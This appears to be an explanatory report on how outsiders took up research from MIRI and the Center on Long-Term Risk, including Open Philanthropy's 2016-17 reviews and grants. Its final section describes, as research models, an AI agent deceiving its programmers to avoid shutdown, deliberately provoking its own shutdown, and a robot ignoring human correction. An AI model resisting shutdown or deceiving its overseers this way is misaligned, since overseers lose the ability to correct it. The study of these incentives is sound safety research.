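# Worldview-specific AI safety organizations and the use of their research by others

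## What a worldview-specific organization is, and how neglect of its research can be explained

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Universities and AI companies do much of this research, but small nonprofits have also done a good deal of it, and some of them are worldview-specific. A *worldview-specific organization* is a research organization whose founders, staff or donors largely share a distinctive outlook on ethics or on how to form beliefs, and this outlook shapes what it studies. Two well-documented examples are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which came out of the rationalist community, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which came out of suffering-focused ethics.

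Whether such ties affect other people's use of the research is an open question. This report calls this use *transfer*, and it takes four forms: outsiders can cite the research, fund it, hire from the organization, or build further research on it. One can happen without another. A citation may be one line in a list of earlier work, or a rebuttal. A new employer may want a researcher's skills and have no interest in the old project. Funders can give money for reasons other than the research. For example, in 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder with close ties to effective altruism, gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about its technical work. Further research by others is probably the best sign of transfer, since a person has to understand a result to extend it, but it is also hard to count, because people can rebuild an idea under another name.

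Being an outsider is also a matter of degree. Open Philanthropy considered MIRI part of the effective altruism community and listed MIRI's closeness to its own values among the reasons for the grant, so it was less of an outsider to MIRI than a government science agency would have been.

### The outlooks and the two organizations

The rationalist community is a network of people who study how to form true beliefs and make decisions that achieve their goals. It formed around a few blogs, above all LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in 2009. Its members draw on probability theory and psychological research on cognitive biases. Much of their shared vocabulary comes from the Sequences, a long series of essays that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009. One of the community's main worries is that a superintelligent AI could escape human control.

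Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, counting everyone's interests equally. It took its name in 2011 and overlaps heavily with the rationalist community, though some people belong to one and reject the other. For AI safety it matters largely as a source of money. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in a publication that covers AI, Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million, counting from January 2024, into groups preparing for transformative AI. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which gives some idea of how small this world is.)

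Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. Some adherents hold that reducing suffering is the only moral aim, while others accept several aims and give this one extra weight. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) holds the second, milder kind of view. Its staff write on the *About us* page that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh suffering, especially extreme suffering, and they combine this with a commitment to other values and to cooperation.

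An *s-risk* is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. The Center for Reducing Suffering, another group with the same ethics, starts from the premise on its *About us* page that suffering matters equally whenever it occurs. The page adds that the long-term future probably contains the vast majority of sentient beings, so anyone who wants to reduce as much suffering as possible should focus on that future, and first on the outcomes with the most intense suffering. Gloor connected this concern to AI in *Our Mission*, a text from CLR's earlier years, arguing that a superintelligence could invent the technology for rapid space colonization and would be very good at preserving its own goals. Whoever influences those goals might therefore affect the future for thousands or even millions of years. An s-risk could come about without anyone being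 cruel. Gloor compared this to factory farming, which grew out of cheaper methods of production while attitudes to animals were improving.

A reader can reject any of these steps. Someone who doubts that anybody can predictably influence the far future has little reason to read on, however good the later work is.

Yudkowsky founded MIRI, the older organization, in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He first wanted to speed up the development of AI, but came to think that it could be dangerous. As Open Philanthropy understood it, the staff spent several years mainly writing for the public, trying to influence intellectuals and co-hosting a conference, the Singularity Summit. Singularity University, a separate organization, acquired the summit in December 2012, and as part of the deal the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion. MIRI (2013) said it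 chose a bland name because researchers had said in market research that they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". It had also handed its rationality work to a spin-off, the Center for Applied Rationality, and now meant to do only research. Its main program became agent foundations, mathematical research on how an ideal agent should reason and decide. That period is largely over. MIRI (2025) described its main focus as technical research from 2000 to about 2022 and as raising an alarm since then, though Open Philanthropy dated the start of full-time technical research to 2013. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the staff had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem (how to give AI systems the aims people intend) in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced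 development. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

CLR began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute. Its co-founder Brian Tomasik had been posting essays on ethics and suffering since 2006, and according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, he ran a Facebook poll on what to call a new organization for research on future suffering. Volunteers did all the work in the first year, and in 2014 the institute spent $28,422, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page. It was a project of a Swiss charity, the Effective Altruism Foundation. Its writers produced some of the earliest texts on s-risks, including an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor in 2016 and a talk by Max Daniel at an effective altruism conference in 2017. The organization took its present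 name in March 2020, and its operations moved to an independent British charity at the end of 2021. Its stated aim today is to address worst-case risks from advanced AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes two streams of research. One stream, part of a turn to experiments on language models, studies *model personas*, the stable patterns of character and behavior a model shows across situations. The other develops *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how delegates bargain that leave no party worse off, however the delegates would have bargained.

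MIRI is much larger than the Center on Long-Term Risk. MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and set out to raise $6 million that December, while the Center on Long-Term Risk asked for $400,000 in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). A raw count of citations or hires would therefore favor MIRI even if outsiders treated both groups' work the same way.

### How a shared outlook can hinder the work, and help it

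A result on safe Pareto improvements could be useful to a university economist who studies bargaining. To use it, the economist has to come across it, understand it and judge it worth the time.

Vocabulary can lead outsiders to neglect research in several ways. An economist who searches with the terms of economics will not find a text written in other terms. If the text does come up, familiar words may mislead. When the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) chose its new name, it left out "suffering" because its experience and the feedback it had received suggested that academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism on present-day causes. A reader who gets past the title may also find that each special term depends on other special terms, and so has to learn them before being able to tell whether the research is worth the effort.

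Separate publication venues can also keep outsiders from seeing the research in the first place. Academics follow the journals and conferences of their own field, while many alignment researchers publish first, or only, on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. These posts are not sent to referees from other fields, such as economics, so no outsider has to read them. An outsider who does find one cannot simply publish a reply on the Alignment Forum. Transformer reported that membership depends on the trust of existing members and that a job in AI alignment is not enough.

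Reading lists determine what newcomers know before they start their first project. Someone who has done the reading is better able to follow the next paper, and easier to hire, than someone who hasn't. In August 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) ran a four-week introductory course on safe Pareto improvements, which took five to seven hours a week. CLR planned to hire for that research, so the course also served as a test of fit. It didn't require earlier contact with CLR's work, so a reading list can also introduce newcomers to an organization's research.

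Distrust can contribute to neglect at every stage. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics had long seen the alignment community as they would someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Open Philanthropy thought MIRI was partly responsible, because its way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem or afraid of being associated with it. Both are judgments by informed people, but neither comes with a measurement of how many readers were lost to distrust.

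These ties also have advantages. People with an unusual outlook may work on a problem before anyone else sees it as one. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI was writing publicly and in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001, when very few others paid it much attention. Open Philanthropy's advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that this alone deserved some support. Organizations can also recruit people who share their convictions and will work for little or no pay, as CLR's volunteers did in 2013. Knowing candidates personally saves time in hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger.

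Sympathetic donors are perhaps the most visible advantage. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports CLR, added $1.6 million. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. The total is over $16 million, enough for about two years at the budget MIRI projected for 2026. MIRI was by then raising money mainly for public communication and governance, so the sum does not show late recognition of agent foundations. Such funding may also have a drawback, because an organization that can live on donors who already agree with it has less need to persuade anyone else.

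### Isolation, merit and the same 2.5%

Suppose outsiders make little use of an organization's research. The *isolation explanation* is that they neglect it because they do not encounter it, cannot follow it or distrust its source. The *merit explanation* is that they understand the research but neglect it because they find it weak or not useful. This explanation can apply even to research they think is sound. For example, a reader may understand a paper on s-risks and find it sound, but have no use for it because other risks seem more pressing.

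Some made-up numbers show why the two are hard to separate. Take 1,000 outsiders who could in principle use a result. One in four meets it, which leaves 250 people. Half of those understand it, which leaves 125, and one in five of the 125 finds it useful. So 25 people take it up:

$$0.25 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.025$$

Now suppose that all 1,000 meet the result and understand it, and only 25 find it useful:

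$$1 \times 1 \times 0.025 = 0.025$$

Uptake is 2.5% in both situations, so someone who counts citations or hires sees the same 25 people and cannot tell from the count which situation produced them.

The difference appears when more people read the work. If 1 in 5 people find the result useful, the number of users would rise from 25 to 200 once everyone had read and understood it. If everyone has already understood it, publicity would add no users. The figure of 200 assumes that the remaining 875 people would judge the result as the first 125 did. This is doubtful, because people who encounter a result early are often already inclined to like it. If only 1 in 20 of the others found it useful, the total would be about 69.

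The example with low exposure also has mixed causes. Uptake falls by a factor of eight because people don't encounter or understand the result, and by a further factor of five because they judge it not useful. Most real cases are probably mixed too, and distrust makes the causes even harder to separate. A person who distrusts the source may never open the paper, which lowers the first number, or may read it more critically and call it useless, which lowers the last number and looks to an outsider just like a judgment of the paper's merit.

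Low uptake alone, then, cannot tell the explanations apart. Three comparisons can help.

A funder can ask outsiders to read the work, as Open Philanthropy did when it commissioned academic reviews of MIRI's papers in 2016. If the reviewers are unimpressed, lack of exposure to the research cannot be the reason. They may still not have understood it, since a reviewer with only a few hours may not learn the unfamiliar vocabulary.

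Comparing topics within one organization also helps, because the name, the donors and much of the staff stay the same. If outsiders take up one topic and ignore another, distrust of the organization cannot fully explain the neglect. The topics may still differ in venue and vocabulary as well as in quality, so the most informative comparisons are between topics published in the same venue and in similar language.

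Finally, one can follow an organization that changes its language or methods. If use of the research rises after its staff restate the same ideas in other people's terms, that supports the isolation explanation. But organizations seldom change one thing at a time. MIRI changed its name and activities in the same winter. Within about a year, the Center on Long-Term Risk took a new name, moved to London, hired a new research director and published a new research agenda on cooperation and conflict. A rise in citations of its work after March 2020 could come from any of these changes.

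## What outside reviewers made of MIRI's research in 2016 and 2017

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to help MIRI grow. MIRI had a budget of about $2 million a year, and a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have let it hire four to six more full-time researchers. But Open Philanthropy's staff could not tell how good the research was. It did not always fit into an academic subfield, and they knew of few people who clearly had the right background to judge it. So they arranged for experts to read a sample of the work closely, which means the experts' opinions of it can't be explained by a lack of exposure.

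### Five results and the people who read them

MIRI submitted results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially noteworthy, favoring work by newer staff at the funder's request. The funder wanted to see what another new hire might contribute and to avoid older work that might have involved Paul Christiano, who was by then one of the funder's technical advisors.

All five results belonged to *highly reliable agent design*, the core of agent foundations. Four dealt with *logical uncertainty*, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or refute. A reviewer quoted in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gave the example of a very distant decimal digit of π. Nobody has calculated the digit, so a probability of about 1/10 that it is a 7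 seems right, but traditional probability theory allows only 0 or 1 because the digit is already fixed.

*Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, looks for a program $M$ that takes a statement $f$ and a number $n$, which stands roughly for thinking time. The program returns a provisional probability, which approaches a final value as $n$ grows:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} M(n,f) = \Pr(f)$$

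As it runs, the program also has to keep its probabilities consistent with the logical relations between statements. For instance, if two statements can't both be true, their probabilities should add up to at most 1, even while nobody knows which is true.

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, studies a forecaster that has to predict the results of longer and longer computations, and so waits longer and longer to find out whether its earlier predictions were right. The paper shows that in general no method can match the best forecaster in a given group. If the group contains an ideal forecaster, however, the paper's algorithm matches it in the long run. The other two results on logical uncertainty were *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, and logical induction, a method for learning to predict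 mathematical facts. Logical induction grew out of the two Garrabrant papers, and MIRI had not yet written it up.

The fifth result was about programs that reason about themselves. Suppose a program may replace itself with a new version, but only after proving that the new version is safe. By Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a consistent logic powerful enough for such proofs cannot prove its own consistency, so under the obvious design the program has no general proof that it can trust a successor that uses the same logic. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a partial way around this in HOL, a logic used in proof-checking software. Their system reasons about a program that checks proofs about programs that check proofs, and so on. The number of levels depends on how many very large sets one assumes exist.

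Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written works in detail. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as external reviewers. One reviewed the HOL paper, because qualified reviewers were hard to find, and two reviewed each of the others. That makes seven reviews from eight people, and the write-up doesn't explain the difference. No external reviewer saw the work on logical induction, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk.

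Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked the external reviewers whether the results were sound, new, hard to get and significant for understanding reasoning. He left it to the advisors to judge whether the research would make AI safer. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, much of it talking with MIRI's staff. At the end, the advisors met for a day with Beckstead, Dewey and Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director.

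### The verdicts and the grant

Overall, both groups found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy said its advisors thought the total output was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisors added that a supervised student would have got much further.

Open Philanthropy published nine of the reviews, five external and four by advisors. They cover three of the papers and are more uneven than the summary suggests. One computer scientist was very interested in how a reasoner with limited resources should estimate probabilities, but didn't think *Inductive Coherence* helped much. Its algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially in $n$, and anyone who had to stop it early and act couldn't tell how far the provisional probability was from the final one. The same reviewer had glanced at two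 or three other MIRI papers and thought the authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities".

Reviewers thought less of the paper on delays. One thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. Another estimated that a junior professor or postdoc would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write the argument up correctly. That reviewer also found mistakes in the main proof, though probably fixable ones. The gap between the two estimates suggests that such judgments are rough, even when both are unfavorable.

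The HOL paper was the clear exception. Its external reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project right away, called the paper exceptionally well written and considered the result an important milestone. The reviewer's main complaint was that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual program that updates itself. Both advisors whose reviews are public thought it made progress on the problem it set itself, but doubted that the problem would matter. One of them expected future AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb and so felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". (Kosoy's draft got very mixed reviews, which the funder did not publish.)

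The advisors generally did not believe that solving agent foundations problems would be crucial for reducing AI risks. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential compared with other research Open Philanthropy could support. It called the judgment about potential particularly tentative.

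The funder turned down the $1.5 million a year and gave $500,000 for one year, with a good chance of renewal. Its staff thought a case could be made for any figure between nothing and $1.5 million. Some of their reasons for giving the grant had little to do with the five results. MIRI was unlikely to find much money from traditional sources, so a grant could make a large difference if the skeptics were wrong. MIRI was also unusually pessimistic about standard safety measures, and the funder thought it healthy for some people in the field to look for ways those measures could fail. Part of the money was compensation for the large amount of time MIRI's senior staff had put into the review.

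### What MIRI had predicted

MIRI had told the funder beforehand that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more back-and-forth with its researchers than they had time for. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016), by then MIRI's executive director, published the forecasts he had sent to Beckstead before the reviews began. He warned that he had not thought hard about the numbers.

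| Work | Soares's chance of a "good" external verdict | External verdict |
|---|---|---|
| HOL paper | 10% | One reviewer, clearly impressed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | Two reviewers, neither impressed |
| Paper on delays | 8% | Two reviewers, both critical |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | Two reviewers, with the paper's reviews very mixed overall |
| *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* | 40% or more | No review |

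If MIRI's prediction was right, the external reviews were a weak test. Suppose a skeptic who thought the research worthless gave a 95% chance that a reviewer would rate the paper on delays as less than good. Soares, who thought the research valuable, gave 92%. An unfavorable review should then move the odds toward the skeptic by a factor of only

$$\frac{0.95}{0.92} \approx 1.03$$

The last paper in the table would have made a better test. Soares gave at most a 60% chance of a verdict below "good". If the skeptic again gave 95%, an unfavorable review would have moved the odds by a factor of at least $0.95/0.60 \approx 1.6$. The skeptic's figure is made up, but any high figure gives the same ordering.

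MIRI's staff complained that the funder had left out the only paper in the batch written with academic publication and outreach in mind. It solved a problem in game theory about whether agents can reason well about other agents as complex as themselves, and an established AI conference, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, accepted it. MIRI had counted five results, with *Inductive Coherence* and the paper on delays together as one and the game theory paper as another. Soares later said that the game theory paper had failed to meet the funder's other criteria. The rule about Christiano may have been one of them, since he had co-written an earlier paper on the same method. If so, the funder had a sensible reason, but it still left out the paper that academics would have found easiest to judge.

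Before the reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky had written to Soares that the techniques which end up in a safe AI would probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He thought complicated proofs were more often a sign that MIRI was still confused. That may be true of some good theory, but predicting a poor reception in advance can be too convenient, because reviewers would say the same about results that really are trivial. A reader who accepts Yudkowsky's account therefore needs another sign of quality.

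Soares said he would have been very surprised by an advisor who felt able to say exactly why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, understood *Inductive Coherence*, and still thought the result had no bearing on the question. Such a review would have been good evidence for the merit explanation, but none of the published reviews fits that description. The advisor who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* left blank the question of how MIRI connected it to AI risk, and thought it very possible that they had misunderstood the result. The advisor who reviewed the paper on delays was "not entirely sure" which obstacles MIRI had in mind, and offered guesses.

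MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative and the criticisms as reasonable. It was still more confident than the reviewers that the two Garrabrant papers were steps in the right direction, because the papers had led directly to logical induction. If the reviewers could not see this, it wrote, the papers may have explained it badly, or it may have been impossible to see from the papers alone. Soares agreed that neither paper was compelling by itself. He found it interesting that the simplest way to respect logical relations did not fit together with the simplest way to learn from statistical patterns. A reviewer who saw one paper at a time could easily miss this.

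Soares conceded other points too. Taylor published clarifications of the faulty proof, and Soares wrote that the notation in the paper on delays was more unusual than it needed to be, since "we aren't natives to this subfield". The best-received paper, by contrast, was co-written by a specialist, Kumar, who was a major contributor to the HOL software. It had appeared at a conference on theorem proving and said almost nothing about AI safety, which Soares had expected to count against it. Its success fits the isolation explanation, because it addressed an established field in that field's language. It fits the merit explanation equally well if Fallenstein and Kumar had produced the strongest result. Only one external reviewer assessed the paper, so there is little evidence to decide between the two explanations.

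Some of the disagreement was about how to make advanced AI safe, rather than about the mathematics or the writing. Soares thought that it would be very hard to align an AI smarter than humans without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought that basic research could influence what kind of advanced AI people build first. He expected these two beliefs to explain most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisors'. If someone understands a paper but rejects it because they don't share such beliefs, that fits the merit explanation. But these beliefs are part of the worldview that MIRI's staff share, so a worldview can limit the use of research even among careful readers.

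### Dewey's case that barriers explain only part of the neglect

In 2017 Dewey published his own view of highly reliable agent design. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, and that some mistakes in designing an advanced AI could be catastrophic. He doubted that a complete theory built from axioms would help prevent such mistakes, because he knew of no one who had used such a theory to design or repair a real AI system. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer can run, came closest to the kind of theory MIRI wanted. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that it inspired their work, but this was a much weaker benefit than MIRI hoped for.

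Dewey put the chance that the research would apply to advanced AI at roughly 25%. Given how few AI researchers supported it, he thought it had about a 20% chance of helping significantly if it reached maturity and people did little other alignment research. He was also about 75% confident that other research was more promising, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve of. If that approach worked, it would leave little for MIRI's theory to add. This lowered his estimate to about 10%. The estimates are loose and do not all measure the same thing, but the largest drop came from comparing the research with an alternative that looked better.

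He took the lack of support among AI researchers as evidence against the work. He reasoned that good basic science should win over a fair number of outsiders, even if its style is foreign to them. He accepted that social dynamics and communication problems explained part of the gap, since MIRI was outside academia and described its motives very differently from how most academic papers do, but he argued that these factors did not explain enough of it.

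The reviews seemed thoughtful and accurate to Dewey, which he took as one reason to doubt that the reviewers were prejudiced against MIRI. Reviewers put off by MIRI's reputation or style, he argued, would have written less accurate and more sweepingly dismissive reviews, and would hardly have praised the HOL paper. The published reviews support him on the mathematics. One advisor pointed out an imprecise statement Soares had made about probability theory, and Soares called it a good point. Reviewers did make some mistakes. One reviewer of the paper on delays proposed a standard algorithm, although the paper contains an example on which, according to Soares, that algorithm fails. Dewey was too generous, however, in saying that reviewers had also accurately described how the papers were meant to relate to AI risk. For both papers on logical uncertainty, the published advisor reviews leave that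 question blank or guess at the answer, and the external reviewers were not required to address it. The reviews are therefore good evidence against prejudice, but much weaker evidence that the reviewers understood why MIRI wanted these results.

Dewey relied most heavily on the four advisors, whom he considered among the outsiders best qualified to judge MIRI's work. He had talked with them at length. He had less contact with the external reviewers, so he was only moderately confident that social barriers had not shaped their opinions. The advisors knew the alignment problem and took it seriously, so they were unlikely to dismiss MIRI for worrying about it.

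The reviewers were close to the funder, and some were closer to MIRI than others. Christiano had written papers with MIRI's researchers. According to MIRI, all four had just written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on safety problems in machine learning, and the funder had said it was interested in supporting similar work. An Open Philanthropy (2017) grant page from the following spring discloses that Amodei and Christiano lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. (The page does not say when they moved in, so they may not have shared a house during the review.) The reviewers' views were not independent of one another or of the funder's. Dewey's were not independent either, because his preferred alternative drew heavily on Christiano's writing. None of this implies bad faith, and the reviewers may have had excellent reasons for choosing a different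 research program from MIRI's.

The two people who knew MIRI's thinking best reached different conclusions about its research. Christiano had thought about the relevant topics the longest of the advisors and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI, and Open Philanthropy wondered whether he understood the problem more deeply. His optimism is consistent with the others being held back by a lack of understanding, but someone who already liked the work would also have been more likely to collaborate on it. Dewey spent 100 hours on the research and remained doubtful. Critics of MIRI asked who would ever be persuaded if he was not. Soares replied that notes Dewey had written halfway through showed many misunderstandings, and Soares blamed himself for not checking earlier. The misunderstandings show that the ideas were hard to convey even when both people were trying.

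Dewey also compared MIRI's topics with one another. Academic researchers had taken up corrigibility (getting an AI system to accept correction or shutdown) and the problem of specifying human values, both of which MIRI had helped to raise. General distrust of MIRI would have held these topics back too. This is probably his best argument, because it doesn't depend on how well a few reviewers understood a paper. But those topics may have been easier to explain to machine learning researchers.

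He made an exception for decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. He was fairly sure that MIRI had taken a very significant step forward in the philosophical part of this subject, and he blamed social dynamics and communication for the fact that few professional philosophers had adopted the work. His confidence came mostly from conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had evaluated it seriously, and partly from the absence of good objections. He thought the same factors could in principle explain why AI researchers had not adopted the rest of the agenda, but he knew of no comparable group of experts who had studied it and been convinced.

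That position is consistent, though it rests on a few private conversations. Dewey counted decision theory as part of highly reliable agent design, so the position also requires distinguishing a theory's value as philosophy from its usefulness for building a safe AI. But if barriers could keep good work in one part of the agenda from being noticed, a low number of supporters is weaker evidence against the other parts. A later summary of the public debate, *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, lays out several arguments for the research and the objections to each, because it was unclear what the two sides disagreed about.

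### One enthusiastic reader and $3.75 million

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, this was two and a half times the 2016 grant and not far below the sum it had turned down. Open Philanthropy said the change was largely due to a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher, whom it did not name. The researcher was interested in AI safety, and at least one close advisor and the machine-learning community in general rated them as outstanding. Until then Open Philanthropy had found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical research.

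The reviewer was close to what Dewey had been missing, an expert who had studied part of the agenda and found it convincing. But this was one person, already interested in safety, and the other advisors had not been persuaded. On balance, their opinions still left the funder skeptical of the research. However, the funder said the case that the work had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable had become "much more robust". A funder willing to bet on long shots can increase a grant on that basis without expecting the research to succeed.

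The episode is hard to assign to either explanation because both the reader and the work had changed. It looks like isolation if the right reader had been missing all along. But logical induction was also a newer result than the papers the external reviewers had seen, and MIRI considered it more significant. The funder also had a reason unrelated to either change. By 2017 it had made several more grants in AI safety, and it worried less that a large one to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement.

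Shared values helped again, as they had in 2016. The funder listed "value alignment with us" as part of the original case for support, so the growth of the grant does not show that outsiders in general had come to accept agent foundations. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) adds that the larger sum depended on whether MIRI could raise the other half of its budget from other supporters. This condition kept MIRI from relying on a single funder, but the other donors could be just as sympathetic to MIRI as the funder was.

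MIRI's outlook helped it with Open Philanthropy, which shared its concerns, but its manner made it harder to reach the mainstream researchers whose opinion Dewey was treating as evidence. Open Philanthropy saw a risk that MIRI's "relatively idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" communication and some unprofessional behavior by its staff would put these researchers off. It also worried about how little MIRI had to do with academia. Only one recently hired staff member, Taylor, had much hands-on experience with machine learning.

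Open Philanthropy later granted MIRI $2,652,500 over two years, including money added in November 2019. Its view of the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI had changed little, and it left the amount to the combined judgment of a committee for effective altruism support.

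## Which of MIRI's ideas other researchers took up

The 2016 reviewers read MIRI's papers because a funder asked them to. Nobody asked the rest of the field, so other researchers used the ideas they found worth the effort. Four ideas that came from MIRI and its collaborators are corrigibility, learned optimization, logical induction and functional decision theory. Other researchers took these up to very different degrees, so general distrust of MIRI cannot fully explain how they were received.

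### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

An AI system is *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argued that most goals give an agent a reason to resist. An agent that maximizes some quantity will usually get less of it once somebody changes its goal, so it does better by preventing the change. This holds even if the agent understands that its programmers meant to give it a different goal. Three of the paper's authors worked at MIRI and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI (2014) announced the paper in October 2014, and it appeared the following January at a workshop of AAAI, a large AI conference.

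The authors asked for more than obedience to an off switch. A corrigible system should not deceive or manipulate its programmers, should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and should make sure that any new system it builds is corrigible too. To get a problem small enough for mathematics, they imagined an agent with a shutdown button and set five criteria:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
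2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. It has no incentive to cause the pressing.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects it pursues its normal goal.

The second and third criteria pull against each other. Suppose that ordinary work is worth 10 to the agent and that the programmers will press the button with probability 0.4. The agent gets a reward $c$ for shutting down when they do. By deceiving them, at a cost of 1, it could lower the probability to 0.1. (These numbers are made up, but the structure is the paper's.) Its expected values are

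$$\text{honest: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4c \qquad \text{deceptive: } 0.9 \times 9 + 0.1c$$

Deception has a higher expected value for the agent than honest work whenever $c$ is below 7. Raising the reward creates the opposite problem. If the agent can give up 1 to alarm the programmers, so that they press the shutdown button with probability 0.9, its expected value is $0.1 \times 9 + 0.9c$, which is higher than that of honest work whenever $c$ is above 10.2. The agent might then do something harmful on purpose to get itself switched off.

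Soares and colleagues could avoid both problems in the simple model by setting $c$ equal to the most the agent could earn if nobody pressed the button, which is 10 here. The agent is then indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Armstrong had already worked out a more general version of this technique. But an indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the button working, and none of the proposals in the paper met all five criteria. Soares and colleagues described the problem as wide open.

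They also dismissed two easier answers. They thought penalties for deception would only lead the agent to search for forms of influence that the penalties did not cover, and that uncertainty about the goal would not be enough either. In their example, an agent that has to maximize people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

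### How Berkeley researchers restated the problem

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and two colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (2016) built a model on the second of those rejected answers. They credited the earlier paper and called their model similar in spirit to the shutdown problem. The robot in the model tries to maximize value for a human but does not know exactly what the human values. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

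For example, an action might be worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, where the human knows the actual value but the robot does not.

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{act at once:} \quad & 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2\\
\text{switch off:} \quad & 0\\
\text{defer to the human:} \quad & 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6
\end{aligned}$$

The expected value of deferring is 4 higher because the human will allow the action only when it is good. The robot therefore gains by leaving the switch alone, without anyone having to tune a reward for shutting down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for any action whose value the robot thinks could be positive or negative, provided the human chooses rationally. They compared the result to the well-known theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

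The Berkeley model improved on indifference by giving the robot a positive reason to keep its off switch working and a way to tell a human's decision from a lightning strike, which carries no information about what the human wants. The paper's language also helped, since games, beliefs and the value of information are standard material in economics and AI. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published it in 2017 in the main track of IJCAI, one of the oldest AI conferences.

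The restatement also had a drawback, because it made deference depend on the human being a good judge. If the human picks the wrong option with probability $e$, deferring in the example is worth $6 - 10e$, and the robot should act on its own once $e$ passes 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But the robot tolerates less human error as it becomes more confident, even when its confidence is misplaced and people would want to switch it off. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good gains only 0.1 by deferring to a perfect judge, and it should ignore any human who errs more than 1% of the time.

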